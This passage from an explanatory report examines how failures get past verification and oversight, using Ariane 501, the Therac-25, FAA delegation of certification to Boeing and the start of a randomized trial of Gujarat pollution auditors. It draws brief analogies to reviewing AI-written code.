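Engineers had another chance to find the fault at the Functional Simulation Facility, on the site of the Industrial Architect, the company responsible for the launcher as a whole. They simulated many flights in closed loop, meaning that the on-board computer's commands changed the simulated rocket's motion, which in turn changed the data the computer received. They tested normal trajectories, degraded trajectories and equipment failures. They used many items of real equipment but replaced the SRIs with software that simulated them.

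The original plan for the system tests was to include the real SRIs and feed them artificial sensor signals, but in 1992 the programme decided to simulate the SRIs instead. The Board considered the reasons technically valid, but it saw "a definite risk" in treating the SRI as validated because it had passed its own tests or had flown on the older rocket. Engineers can reasonably replace a unit with a simulator if earlier tests have covered it completely. Here the system tests relied on the equipment tests, which were based on a specification that left out the trajectory.

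The reviews also failed to find the problem. They involved all the major partners and some outside experts, and Lions acknowledged that reviewers on a programme of this size deal successfully with thousands of problems. But they did not fully analyse the limits of the alignment software or realise that the tests could not expose them. The reason for leaving the three variables unprotected was not given directly in the source code, and because there was so much documentation, the assumption behind that decision was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

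The Ariane 501 failure came from a shared mistake, not regulatory capture. Everyone with a say in the matter thought that the Ariane 5 trajectory was irrelevant to the SRI. Moving the checkers to a different employer would have changed little unless somebody had also given them the trajectory. The Board did not report that anyone had hidden the fault, overruled a worried engineer or pressed a reviewer to approve the SRI, and the companies gained nothing from the failure. The Board might not have noticed commercial pressure, since ESA and CNES appointed it, the project teams supplied much of its information, and its terms of reference were about technical causes and tests, but the shared mistake is enough to explain the failure.

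### What the Inquiry Board recommended

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* gives the Board's 14 recommendations in full. Some deal directly with the fault, such as switching off alignment right after lift-off. Four others, R4, R9, R10 and R12, are about how people check software and apply well beyond rockets.

The simplest recommendation, R10, is that the programme include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. If the specification had included that data, a tester working only from it would have had to test the SRI on an Ariane 5 trajectory.

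The Board's recommendation R4 is to hold a separate software qualification review for each item of equipment that contains software. The Industrial Architect must take part and report on complete system testing, and the reviewers must be told of every restriction on the equipment's use. For the SRI, one restriction would have been that BH must not exceed 32,767 while alignment is running. The Board thought that declaring such restrictions should be mandatory for any mission-critical device and would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

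Recommendation R12 of the Ariane 501 inquiry was to review justification documents as carefully as code and to find a better way to keep the two consistent. In these documents, engineers explain why a design decision is safe. A reviewer who read only the code would have seen an unprotected conversion with no explanation, and the assumption behind it would have been hard to find in the very large set of documents.

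R9 recommends that people from outside the project help review specifications, code and justification documents, and that reviews "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". The advice about substance probably matters more here, since outside experts had already taken part in the reviews. A reviewer who checked whether the conversions had been analysed would have found that they had, and that four variables had been protected as a result. To find the fault, the reviewer had to ask how large BH would get on Ariane 5.

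The same distinction applies to a rule that automatically merges an AI model's code once the tests, the proof and the AI review have all passed. The rule confirms that the checks were done, but not that anyone considered the substance. That depends on what the AI reviewer did and whether it had the information to question the specification.

ESA announced in its press release *Ariane 501* (1996), issued with the Board's report, that the programme would act on all the recommendations. The changes included switching off or inhibiting alignment after lift-off, no longer shutting down the processor after a fault, and running real trajectories on the SRI's electronics.

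### A proof that holds on both rockets

It is natural to ask whether a formal proof would have prevented the accident. Suppose the programmers had given the conversion a contract like the one for the refund function:

- Before the conversion, the input x must satisfy −32,768 ≤ x ≤ 32,767 (the precondition).
- Afterwards, the result is x rounded to a whole number, and no overflow has occurred (the postcondition).

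A 16-bit signed integer can hold every whole number from −2¹⁵ = −32,768 to 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767. Both ends of the permitted range are whole numbers, so rounding cannot push x past either of them. Every permitted x becomes a whole number that fits in 16 bits, so the conversion cannot overflow.

Nothing in this argument depends on the rocket, so the proof holds on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 alike. But a precondition is an obligation on the caller, meaning the part of the program that uses the conversion. Here the caller is the alignment function, which passes BH to the conversion until about 40 seconds after lift-off. If BH(t) is the value of BH at time t, the caller has to guarantee that

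−32,768 ≤ BH(t) ≤ 32,767 at every t when alignment is running

| | Ariane 4 | Ariane 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversion is safe for every input in the range | Proved | Proved |
| BH stays in the range while alignment is running | True | False about 30 seconds after lift-off |

Further work on the conversion cannot establish whether the second row is true, because BH depends on how the rocket flies. Switching off alignment at lift-off would have made the second row true on Ariane 5 without any change to the conversion or its proof.

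A more ambitious team could have tried to prove the whole SRI program correct. To show that the alignment function always meets its obligation, they would have had to trace BH back to the velocities that the program calculates, and from there to the accelerometer readings. Those readings depend on the rocket's motion, so somebody would have had to write down an assumption about how fast the rocket would move. If they had written down Ariane 4's trajectory, the proof tool would have accepted the entire proof, and the rocket would still have exploded. A proof tool cannot check whether such an assumption matches the rocket that the software will fly on, and this limit matters equally for AI-written programs whose faults lie outside the part that the proof covers.

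### The argument over contracts

A dispute over the Ariane 501 accident began in 1997, when Jézéquel and Meyer, in *Design by Contract*, called it a failure of "reuse specification". They argued that leaving BH unprotected was reasonable, because the analysis behind that decision was right for Ariane 4, and engineers who have shown that something cannot happen may skip the check for it. They found it unacceptable that the module did not precisely state its limits. The requirement that BH fit into 16 bits was in an obscure part of a mission document and nowhere in the code.

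Their remedy was design by contract, a method in which programmers attach preconditions and postconditions to each part of a program. They thought it would "probably" have prevented the crash, for the following reasons:

- Engineers can switch on automatic checks of the contracts during testing, which might have caught the error.
- Engineers can also leave the checks on during flight, although Jézéquel and Meyer conceded that the limits on processor time would probably have ruled this out.
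- Quality assurance staff would have concentrated on the contracts and checked that every call met every precondition. Jézéquel and Meyer considered this the most important reason.

The in-flight checks would have helped little even if the processor had had time to run them, because a violated precondition raises an exception and the SRI's specification required the processor to shut down after any exception.

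Meyer's employer, EiffelSoft, developed Eiffel, a programming language built around contracts, so he had a stake in the answer. The web version of the article, *Put it in the contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997), is blunter, calling reuse without a contract "sheer folly".

Garlington (1997), a Lockheed Martin engineer who had worked on flight-control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, responded to the web version in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. He mainly argued that a contract would have helped only if several things had gone right. The programmers would have had to write a correct precondition even though they thought an overflow was very unlikely. Reviewers with the right expertise would then have had to examine it properly in the code, among a great many others. They would also have needed Ariane 5's flight profile to work out whether BH would stay in range, but the partners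 had deliberately left the profile out of the specification. The reviewer might even have been the engineer who had left it out.

Garlington also found mistakes in the example contract that Jézéquel and Meyer offered as the solution. In the web version, the conversion took an integer as its input, but the real fault occurred while converting a floating-point number, so it would have happened before the software checked the precondition. The example also set an upper limit but no lower one, so it would have accepted a large negative number that does not fit into 16 bits. The printed version has the right input type but still lacks the lower limit. These two experts were writing about this exact fault after the Board had explained it, so their mistakes give some support to Garlington's worry that the person who makes a mistake may also write the contract meant to catch it. The evidence is limited,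 because a short magazine example is not flight software. Garlington added that an independent author would help but could easily make the same error.

Garlington preferred an integrated test with the real SRI and the real trajectory, which the Board had found feasible. Jézéquel later replied that the original paper was much less ambitious than Garlington supposed.

Le Lann had already rejected the idea that the software was at fault. In his view, software engineers are responsible for the size of variables that exist only inside their program. BH depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, so someone responsible for the whole system should have worked out its range and put it in the specification. The programmers implemented the specification correctly. He wrote that the flight would have failed in the same way even if engineers had built every module in hardware or proved every module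 correct against its specification.

Le Lann proposed proving the design of the entire system before anyone writes code. The proof would have started with an explicit list of the variables that depend on the environment, and someone who understood the flight would have had to give the range of each one. He was promoting a method that his group had developed, and he admitted that such methods were too new for anyone to blame the Ariane engineers for not using them. He and the Board disagreed less than it sounds. The Board blamed "specification and design errors in the software", but it also recommended putting the trajectory into the specification and testing the system as a whole.

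Jézéquel and Meyer have a better case on one point than Garlington allowed. The Board thought that declaring a limit on the SRI's use would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory, and a precondition is one way to declare a limit. A reader who sees "BH must not exceed 32,767" knows to ask whether BH will stay within that limit. But someone has to ask and have the trajectory data to answer, and on Ariane 5 those data had been left out by agreement. Garlington and Le Lann therefore seem closer to the truth about why the accident happened, since a contract would have made the fault easier to find but finding it still required the trajectory.

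Developer-run AI verification makes it much easier to write preconditions, since an AI model can write them for every function in a program. But the model still needs information about how the software's new environment differs from the old one, and a short ticket may not include it.

### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, made the Therac-25, a linear accelerator that treated tumours with a beam of electrons or X-rays. Hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from regulators' documents, lawsuits and letters. They could not get detailed information about how AECL developed the software, so part of their account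 is inference.

AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were older accelerators with a computer added for convenience. They could work without the computer and kept their hardware safety features, including interlocks, which prevent the beam from turning on in a dangerous state. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start, made software responsible for more of the safety functions, and decided not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks.

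One programmer developed the Therac-25 software over several years from the Therac-6 program, and AECL's engineers also reused routines from the Therac-20 to handle the electron beam. AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware of the Therac-20 code until after the accidents.

The best-documented Therac-25 accidents happened at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. On March 21, 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but some of the machine's settings were still those for X-rays. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the intended 180.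 He died five months later. Another patient there received an overdose in the same way on April 11 and died three weeks later.

Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then found the same error in the Therac-20. His centre used one to teach students, and whenever a new class started, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. The problem would then disappear for months. Borger worked out that new students edited the settings in unusual ways, and some of these edits triggered the software error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error did no harm beyond the blown fuses.

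The overflow never happened on Ariane 4, so its flight record contained no sign of the fault. The Therac-20's software, by contrast, had been failing ever since the Chicago centre acquired the machine, but people took the symptoms for a nuisance. Ariane 4's trajectory and the Therac-20's circuits had protected users from the software faults, and the engineers who reused the software did not carry over that protection.

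Like the Ariane companies, AECL carried over a hidden fault, but it also controlled much of what its customers and regulators learned about the machine, as happened with the MAX. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the Therac-25 could not have caused an injury there and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then it had investigated an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. After the first Tyler accident, its staff told the hospital's physicist that they knew of no overdoses. AECL's engineers failed to reproduce the Tyler fault, but a hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator eventually worked out how.

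### Reuse credit

AECL's safety case treated the software's age as strong evidence that it was safe. The company's March 1983 safety analysis was a fault tree, which traces how smaller failures could combine into an accident. It assumed that extensive testing, on a simulator and in the field, had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion without justification, and apparently counted only hardware failures. Much like Boeing's probability calculation for MCAS, this very low estimate came from a method that did not measure the danger in question.

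AECL made similar claims after the accidents. It told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had no single test plan for the software because it had tested the hardware and software "separately and together over many years". At a meeting of Therac-25 users, its quality assurance manager said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When users questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

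Hours of use are evidence only about the conditions in which the use took place. Le Lann accepted that a long series of launches could give about as much confidence in Ariane 4 as a proof would, at greater cost. That confidence did not transfer to Ariane 5, because every flight on the new trajectory would take BH out of the range that the old flights had covered. More Ariane 4 launches would not have tested values outside that range. Anyone giving credit for reuse therefore has to know which conditions the old record covers and which of them the new system changes, and finding this out takes much of the analysis that the credit is supposed to save.

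Leveson and Turner argued that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself, and that rewriting a program from scratch may sometimes be safer than reusing it. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found overconfidence in reuse "still rampant". She wrote that government standards sometimes build in the belief that reused software is safer, and that this belief "isn't justified". She also wrote that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. This is an experienced accident investigator's judgement, not a count. It fits Ariane 5 well, but coding errors did contribute to the Therac-25 accidents.

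Regulators can also give credit for reuse. The FDA did not examine every new medical device in detail before hospitals could buy it. For the Therac-25, it required only a pre-market notification, in which the company had to show that its product was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. A comparison with earlier accelerators would have looked reassuring, since the Therac-20 used some of the same code and had not injured anyone through this error. The important difference was that the Therac-25 replaced hardware interlocks with software.

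After the first reports from Tyler, the FDA became much more demanding. It declared the machine defective, asked repeatedly for a proper test plan and documentation, and sent back AECL's correction plan several times. In January 1987, before AECL had installed the corrections, a patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different software error. The redesign eventually included hardware safeguards against software errors, as the Therac-20 already did.

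J. A. Rawlinson of the Ontario Cancer Institute suggested in 1987 that an independent panel should analyse the safety of each new type of accelerator before a jurisdiction allowed its use. He pointed out that few hospital physicists had the time or resources to do this. Such a panel would have been more useful for the Therac-25 than for Ariane 5, because it could have collected accident reports that AECL was not passing on to its customers. If it had also asked hospitals how the Therac-20 behaved, it might have heard about the blown fuses.

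## Audits and surveys: FAA delegation before and after the 737 MAX

The MAX investigators studied an aircraft that had already crashed twice, so their findings give little idea of how often delegation goes wrong. Older accidents, surveys of the people who do the checking, and government audits provide broader evidence. Much of what went wrong on the MAX had happened before, and some of it happened again afterwards.

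### Before the MAX

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner had a rear cargo door that could appear locked when it was not. In June 1972, the door blew out of an American Airlines DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario. The loss of pressure in the hold collapsed part of the cabin floor and damaged control cables, but the crew landed safely. The FAA could have ordered airlines to modify the doors, but its administrator accepted the manufacturer's promise to deal with the problem through service bulletins, which airlines did not have to follow.

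Two weeks after the Windsor incident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, wrote a memo predicting that more doors would open and that airlines would lose aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass the warning on, partly because they worried about who would pay for a redesign. In March 1974, the door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Factory records for that aircraft, stamped by inspectors, listed a modification to the door as complete, although workers had not finished it.

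Delegation explains only part of this, because the FAA's own administrator made the lenient decision in 1972. The case resembles the MAX more closely in that an engineer saw the danger but his warning did not get outside the industry.

The second case is the Boeing 787, which the FAA grounded in January 2013 after lithium-ion batteries failed on two aircraft within nine days. One caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 that had just landed in Boston. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The National Transportation Safety Board's chairman said that February that there had been two such events in fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the expected number of events in that time would have been at most

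λ = 100,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01

and the chance of two or more, treating them as independent, would have been about λ²/2, or one in 20,000. The observed rate was at least 200 times the predicted one. Two events are too few to fix the true rate, but they are enough to reject the estimate.

The Board's investigation of the Boston fire shows how the estimate got through certification. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary, Boeing's safety assessment did not consider the most severe effects of a battery fire, and the FAA's review missed the omission. So FAA staff did examine the evidence, but in an analysis that Boeing had framed. The 787 returned to service after three and a half months, with its battery in an enclosure that could contain a fire.

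By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, mostly about failures to correct known problems or report them promptly. According to the House committee, these investigations found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests represented the company's instead. Boeing settled for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the terms, and agreed that the two most senior people in its ODA unit would not advocate for the company. The agreement took effect in January 2016, two months before Boeing's managers approved the MCAS redesign.

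In *After the Max* (2019), Almond used earlier investigations to argue that when the FAA certified the MAX, its oversight of designees, the outsiders who make findings on its behalf, already fell short of US treaty obligations. Almond is an aviation lawyer who has advised governments on such oversight. He was calling for reform, but the 2015 cases support his argument.

### Surveys of Boeing's representatives

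Boeing and the FAA have asked Boeing's representatives about pressure at least four times. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported pressure or interference | Feared consequences for reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, November 2016 | More than 520 people | 39% | 29% |
| Boeing, 2019 | – | 44% | 37% |
| FAA, May to July 2021 | A sample of Boeing's unit | 35% (conflicts of interest or lack of independence) | – |
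| Boeing, spring 2022 | 71% of just over 1,000 | Just under 14% | 24% |

The 2016 survey is the most relevant to the MAX because Boeing ran it at the height of the aircraft's certification. Of the 39% who perceived undue pressure, 80% had experienced it more than once, so nearly a third of all respondents reported repeated pressure. In their comments, they mentioned workload, schedules, and the confusion of being both a representative and the company's expert on a subject. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the 29% figure, added that Boeing's material on the results warned of a conflict when employees "are asked to develop and then approve" the same proposal.

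Some of the survey's answers were reassuring. More than 80% of respondents were confident that procedures existed to deal with excessive pressure, and Boeing's chief executive told Congress that 97% understood how to report it, though people who know how to report pressure may still be afraid to.

The survey's respondents worked across all of Boeing's commercial aircraft, so it is unclear how many worked on the MAX. The number of people Boeing invited is also unknown, which makes it hard to tell whether those who answered were typical. The survey measured perceived pressure, so it may include some ordinary disagreements with managers and miss pressure so routine that nobody noticed it. It cannot show how many findings changed because of pressure.

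In August 2020, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million over alleged undue pressure on employees who did safety work for the agency, according to Shepardson of Reuters. A year later, the FAA wrote to Boeing about the agency's own survey, saying that the company's culture "appears to hamper members of the ODA unit from communicating openly with the FAA" (quoted in Aviacionaldia, 2021). Boeing had by then been under investigation for the same problem for more than two years.

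The fall to 14% in 2022 looks like a large improvement. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, a reprint of a Seattle Times article, reports that Boeing commissioned Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, to design and run the survey. In the survey, 49% of the engineers thought interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it had got worse.

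A 71% response rate is high for a survey like this, but the people most worried about retaliation may be the least likely to respond. The true share who perceived interference would be about 10% (0.14 × 0.71) if no nonrespondents had perceived it, and about 39% (0.10 + 0.29), the same as in 2016, if all of them had. The true share is probably much closer to 10%, but the questions may also have changed between surveys.

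Soltes played down the 24% who feared retaliation by noting that around 20% of employees at any large multinational say the same. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer who had worked with Boeing's representatives, called the 24% figure "a terrible result". Dostert has the better argument. Unlike an ordinary employee, a representative who keeps quiet withholds information from the regulator, which has relied on that person instead of sending its own engineer.

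### A survey inside the FAA

Many FAA staff also had doubts about how the agency delegated certification. The research organisation MITRE surveyed the FAA's Aviation Safety division between October 2019 and February 2020, interviewed 17 executives and labour leaders, and held focus groups. In the draft results, 43% of respondents said that the FAA does not appropriately delegate certification work to outsiders. In the Aircraft Certification Service, which handles certification within the division, 54% said so, and 56% thought that outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety.

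The 43% who called the FAA's present delegation inappropriate could include people who wanted more of it, although news reports and officials have sometimes treated them all as thinking the FAA delegates too much. The comments suggest that most did think so. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy weapons to a knife fight.

Only about 25% of the division's 7,100 staff answered the survey, according to FlightGlobal, and they answered while the MAX was grounded and the agency was under attack. Because three-quarters of the staff did not answer, the true share who distrusted the arrangement could in principle be anywhere between 11% and 86%. The survey therefore can't give a reliable proportion, but it is good evidence that many hundreds of FAA employees, including certification staff, distrusted the arrangement.

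Congress then required the FAA to survey the division's safety culture every year, as the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* explains. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the questionnaire the FAA built for this purpose.

### The 2021 audit and the reform act

Audits are less exposed to these problems because auditors can demand records. In its 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG examined how the FAA oversaw Boeing's ODA unit in general, not just on the MAX. Besides the weak independence of the unit's staff, the auditors found that the FAA had not yet begun to target its oversight by risk, and that FAA engineers struggled to balance overseeing the unit with their own certification work. The auditors doubted that the existing structure could identify the next serious safety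 problem at the unit.

The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations, and 12 were closed by late June 2026. One of the two still open is to update the FAA's rule on changed products to deal with new technology in old designs. That rule kept the MAX's angle-of-attack vanes outside the review. The other open recommendation is to document procedures in the FAA group that evaluates pilot training, including keeping written records of what it approves. Both concern points on which the MAX certification went wrong. Five years is a long time to leave them open, though changing a federal rule is slow.

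Congress had moved before the audit came out. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on December 27, 2020, and several of its provisions answer particular failures on the MAX:

- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.
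- The FAA must approve each new member of an ODA unit, a choice that companies had previously made for themselves.
- An expert panel must review the safety culture of ODA holders such as Boeing.

Under the second provision, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption about pilots before handing the approval to Boeing. The duty to disclose is harder to judge. It makes withholding information riskier for a company, but the FAA can enforce it only after learning that something is missing.

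The FAA took time to put the act into effect. It published a notice on interference with ODA members in September 2022 and new procedures a year later. In May 2024, a rule took effect that requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards before an accident. Companies have until May 2027 to comply. Boeing had agreed in its 2015 settlement to introduce such a system.

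The expert panel's February 2024 report included findings on retaliation and on a gap between Boeing's managers and other staff over safety (Fortune, 2024). The panel thought that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. This is a problem of financial independence, as IEEE uses the term, because Boeing pays the representatives, and training or a reporting hotline doesn't change that.

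### The door plug and the 2024 audit

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Investigators reported that bolts meant to hold the plug were missing after repairs at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington.

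This was a production failure, whereas MCAS was a design failure. In addition to the type certificate for the design, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate at the end of production, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Boeing's ODA unit used to issue these certificates. The FAA took over issuing them for every 737 MAX in November 2019, and for the 787 in February 2022 because of production problems.

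The Alaska Airlines aircraft must therefore have received its certificate from the FAA, which had withdrawn the delegation four years earlier. FAA inspectors still passed the aircraft with missing bolts. This does not mean they were careless, since the plug sits behind a cabin wall panel, where nobody looking over a finished aircraft would see it. An inspector at the end of the line depends on Boeing's records of earlier work, much as the FAA's engineers depended on Boeing's description of MCAS.

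The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024) explains why the FAA's inspections were catching too little. FAA policy called for at least 18 audits a year of Boeing and its suppliers, or 54 over three years, and the agency carried out more than 300. But final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. If all 300 audits had been the narrow type that examines one part or process, they would have covered fewer than one process in 20, even with no repeats and none at suppliers.

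With so small a sample, the choice of what to inspect matters a great deal, and the FAA had no good way of making it:

- Inspectors largely chose what to audit themselves. A senior FAA official said that new inspectors tend to pick areas in which they already have experience.
- They rarely worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, so they could not see some tasks, such as pressurizing the aircraft, that Boeing did at quieter times.
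- Boeing kept data on which areas and shifts produced the most rework at its 787 assembly plant, but the inspectors who assessed the plant's risks did not ask for it.
- The FAA's audit database recorded a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it. The agency therefore could not work out how often its audits found problems.

The auditors also found that the FAA had not made Boeing supply enough detail about allegations of undue pressure, and that FAA managers had started a request to expand the ODA unit's powers without knowing that investigations into such allegations were under way. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when to return authority to Boeing. The audit made 16 recommendations.

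### The case for delegation

The strongest official defence of delegation came from the Special Committee that reported in January 2020. The committee noted that the FAA had about 7,500 designees and 1,340 certification staff. Between 2013 and 2017 the certification service issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to existing designs, and 10,340 approvals for makers of parts. Many designees work for the FAA only part of the time, so replacing them would take fewer than 7,500 new staff, but still far more than the agency has ever had.

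The second argument for delegation is that the people who know most about a new flight-control system or composite wing usually work for the company building it. If the FAA hired some of them, their knowledge would start to go out of date, and the agency would struggle to match industry pay. Requiring the FAA to make every finding itself could therefore produce worse findings.

Congress has accepted this reasoning repeatedly. Less than four weeks before the Lion Air crash, it passed a law that required the FAA to aim for full use of its delegation powers. Even the 2020 act kept delegation, though it put conditions on it.

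The committee's evidence that the system works is the safety record. Deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. This comparison starts from an exceptionally bad year, in which ValuJet flight 592 and TWA flight 800 were lost, and it leaves out the MAX crashes because both airlines were foreign. Still, flying in the United States became much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated heavily, which makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in itself. Better technology, training and procedures also contributed, so the record does not show that delegation caused the improvement.

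The argument from limited staff is the most persuasive of the three. Delegating routine work makes sense if it frees the FAA's specialists for whatever is most dangerous, which requires the agency to know where the danger is. But the audits found that in 2021 the FAA was not yet directing its oversight of Boeing's unit by risk, and that in 2024 it lacked the data to do so in the factories. A company can also steer specialists away from a feature by playing it down, as Boeing did with MCAS.

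The argument from expertise holds up better. Nobody in the audits or surveys suggests that Boeing's representatives knew less than the FAA's engineers when they certified the MAX. That may be changing, though. In 2021 the FAA complained that Boeing was appointing younger people without the necessary expertise to the unit after experienced engineers left during the pandemic.

### Returning the certificates to Boeing

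The FAA never withdrew Boeing's ODA as a whole, and in May 2025 renewed it for three years. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l'autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026), on September 29, 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. On July 20, 2026, Boeing's unit resumed issuing them for all aircraft of both types.

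The FAA (2026) reported that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or its own inspectors issued the certificates. It added that its inspectors could now spend more time on risks earlier in production. This is sensible after the door plug blowout, provided that the FAA has fixed how it chooses what to inspect.

Having the FAA and Boeing certify aircraft in alternate weeks was a better test than most regulators attempt. The same factories built the aircraft in both sets of weeks, so a difference in findings would probably have come from the inspectors. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and similar findings show only that the two groups noticed similar things, when neither would have noticed that bolts were missing behind a wall panel.

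Eight months is also a short time in which to detect rare faults. Suppose, hypothetically, that Boeing and the FAA had each certified 200 aircraft and that none later turned out to have a dangerous defect. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true defect rate for either group could still be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5%, which would be intolerable for an airliner.

### The missing comparison

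There is even less evidence for design approvals. Neither the audits nor the Special Committee's defence compares the failure rate of findings the FAA delegated with that of findings it kept. Without that comparison, critics can point to MCAS and defenders to the thousands of delegated findings that caused no trouble.

A simple count of failed findings would be misleading. The FAA is supposed to keep the more difficult items, so its own findings might fail more often than delegated ones even if its engineers were better checkers. MCAS would also be hard to classify, since the FAA kept it at first and delegated the final approval later. Accidents are too rare to use as the measure. A fairer test would take random samples of FAA and delegated findings and have a separate team repeat the work without seeing the original conclusions. This would be expensive for aircraft but much cheaper for software,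 where a company could have engineers review a random sample of the changes its AI had approved.

The comparison might also turn out less favourable to the FAA than its critics expect, because Boeing's objections prevailed over the agency's own specialists in another case besides the 787's lightning protection. A letter in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Records* describes a dispute over the MAX's rudder cable, which debris from a bursting engine could cut. FAA specialists wanted Boeing to protect the cable. Boeing objected that design changes would be impractical and mentioned its resources and schedules. The FAA then drafted an issue paper that let Boeing show compliance without a redesign, and at least six FAA specialists refused to agree.

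That paper also said that the agency expected the MAX's new engine to burst as rarely as the old one, because the old one had an excellent service record. This applies reuse credit to a different engine, though the statement was not part of the formal finding. A review panel objected in January 2017 that the old engine's record was not relevant and that two design changes were practical. The FAA certified the MAX two months later, and its managers upheld the paper in June.

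## Field experiments: inspectors chosen and paid by those they inspect

Boeing's representatives reported undue pressure from their employer in several surveys, but there was no similar group paid by someone else to compare them with. Accident inquiries have the same limitation. MCAS got through certification for many reasons, and no investigator could rerun the process with someone else paying the representatives. To learn how much it matters who picks and pays a checker, researchers need similar products checked under different arrangements, and a way to find out the true condition of each product.

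In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which let them change the rules for about half the factories in a pollution audit scheme.

### The audit scheme in Gujarat

The state's High Court set up the scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit an audit every year. Each plant in the trial hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

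The scheme had many formal safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

None of the parties thought the audit system worked. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to have the audit requirement thrown out, on the grounds that the regulator was not following up on the reports.

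### What the trial changed

The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 in a treatment group and left 240 under the old rules as a control group. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they changed four things for the treated plants:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers chose an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
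2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Control plants paid about 24,000 on average.
3. **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges could not audit plants of this class themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

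The accuracy score compared the auditor's reading with the re-check for each pollutant p:

d(p) = (auditor's reading − re-check reading) / s(p)

Here s(p) is the standard deviation of the re-check readings, a measure of how much they vary. The researchers averaged d(p) over six water pollutants and over three air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant that the auditor agreed with the re-checks on average. One weakness is that errors in opposite directions cancel, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still score well.

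Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of control plants. The researchers did not warn the auditors or pass these results to the regulator, so the readings show how auditors behaved when they had no reason to expect a check.

### False reports of compliance

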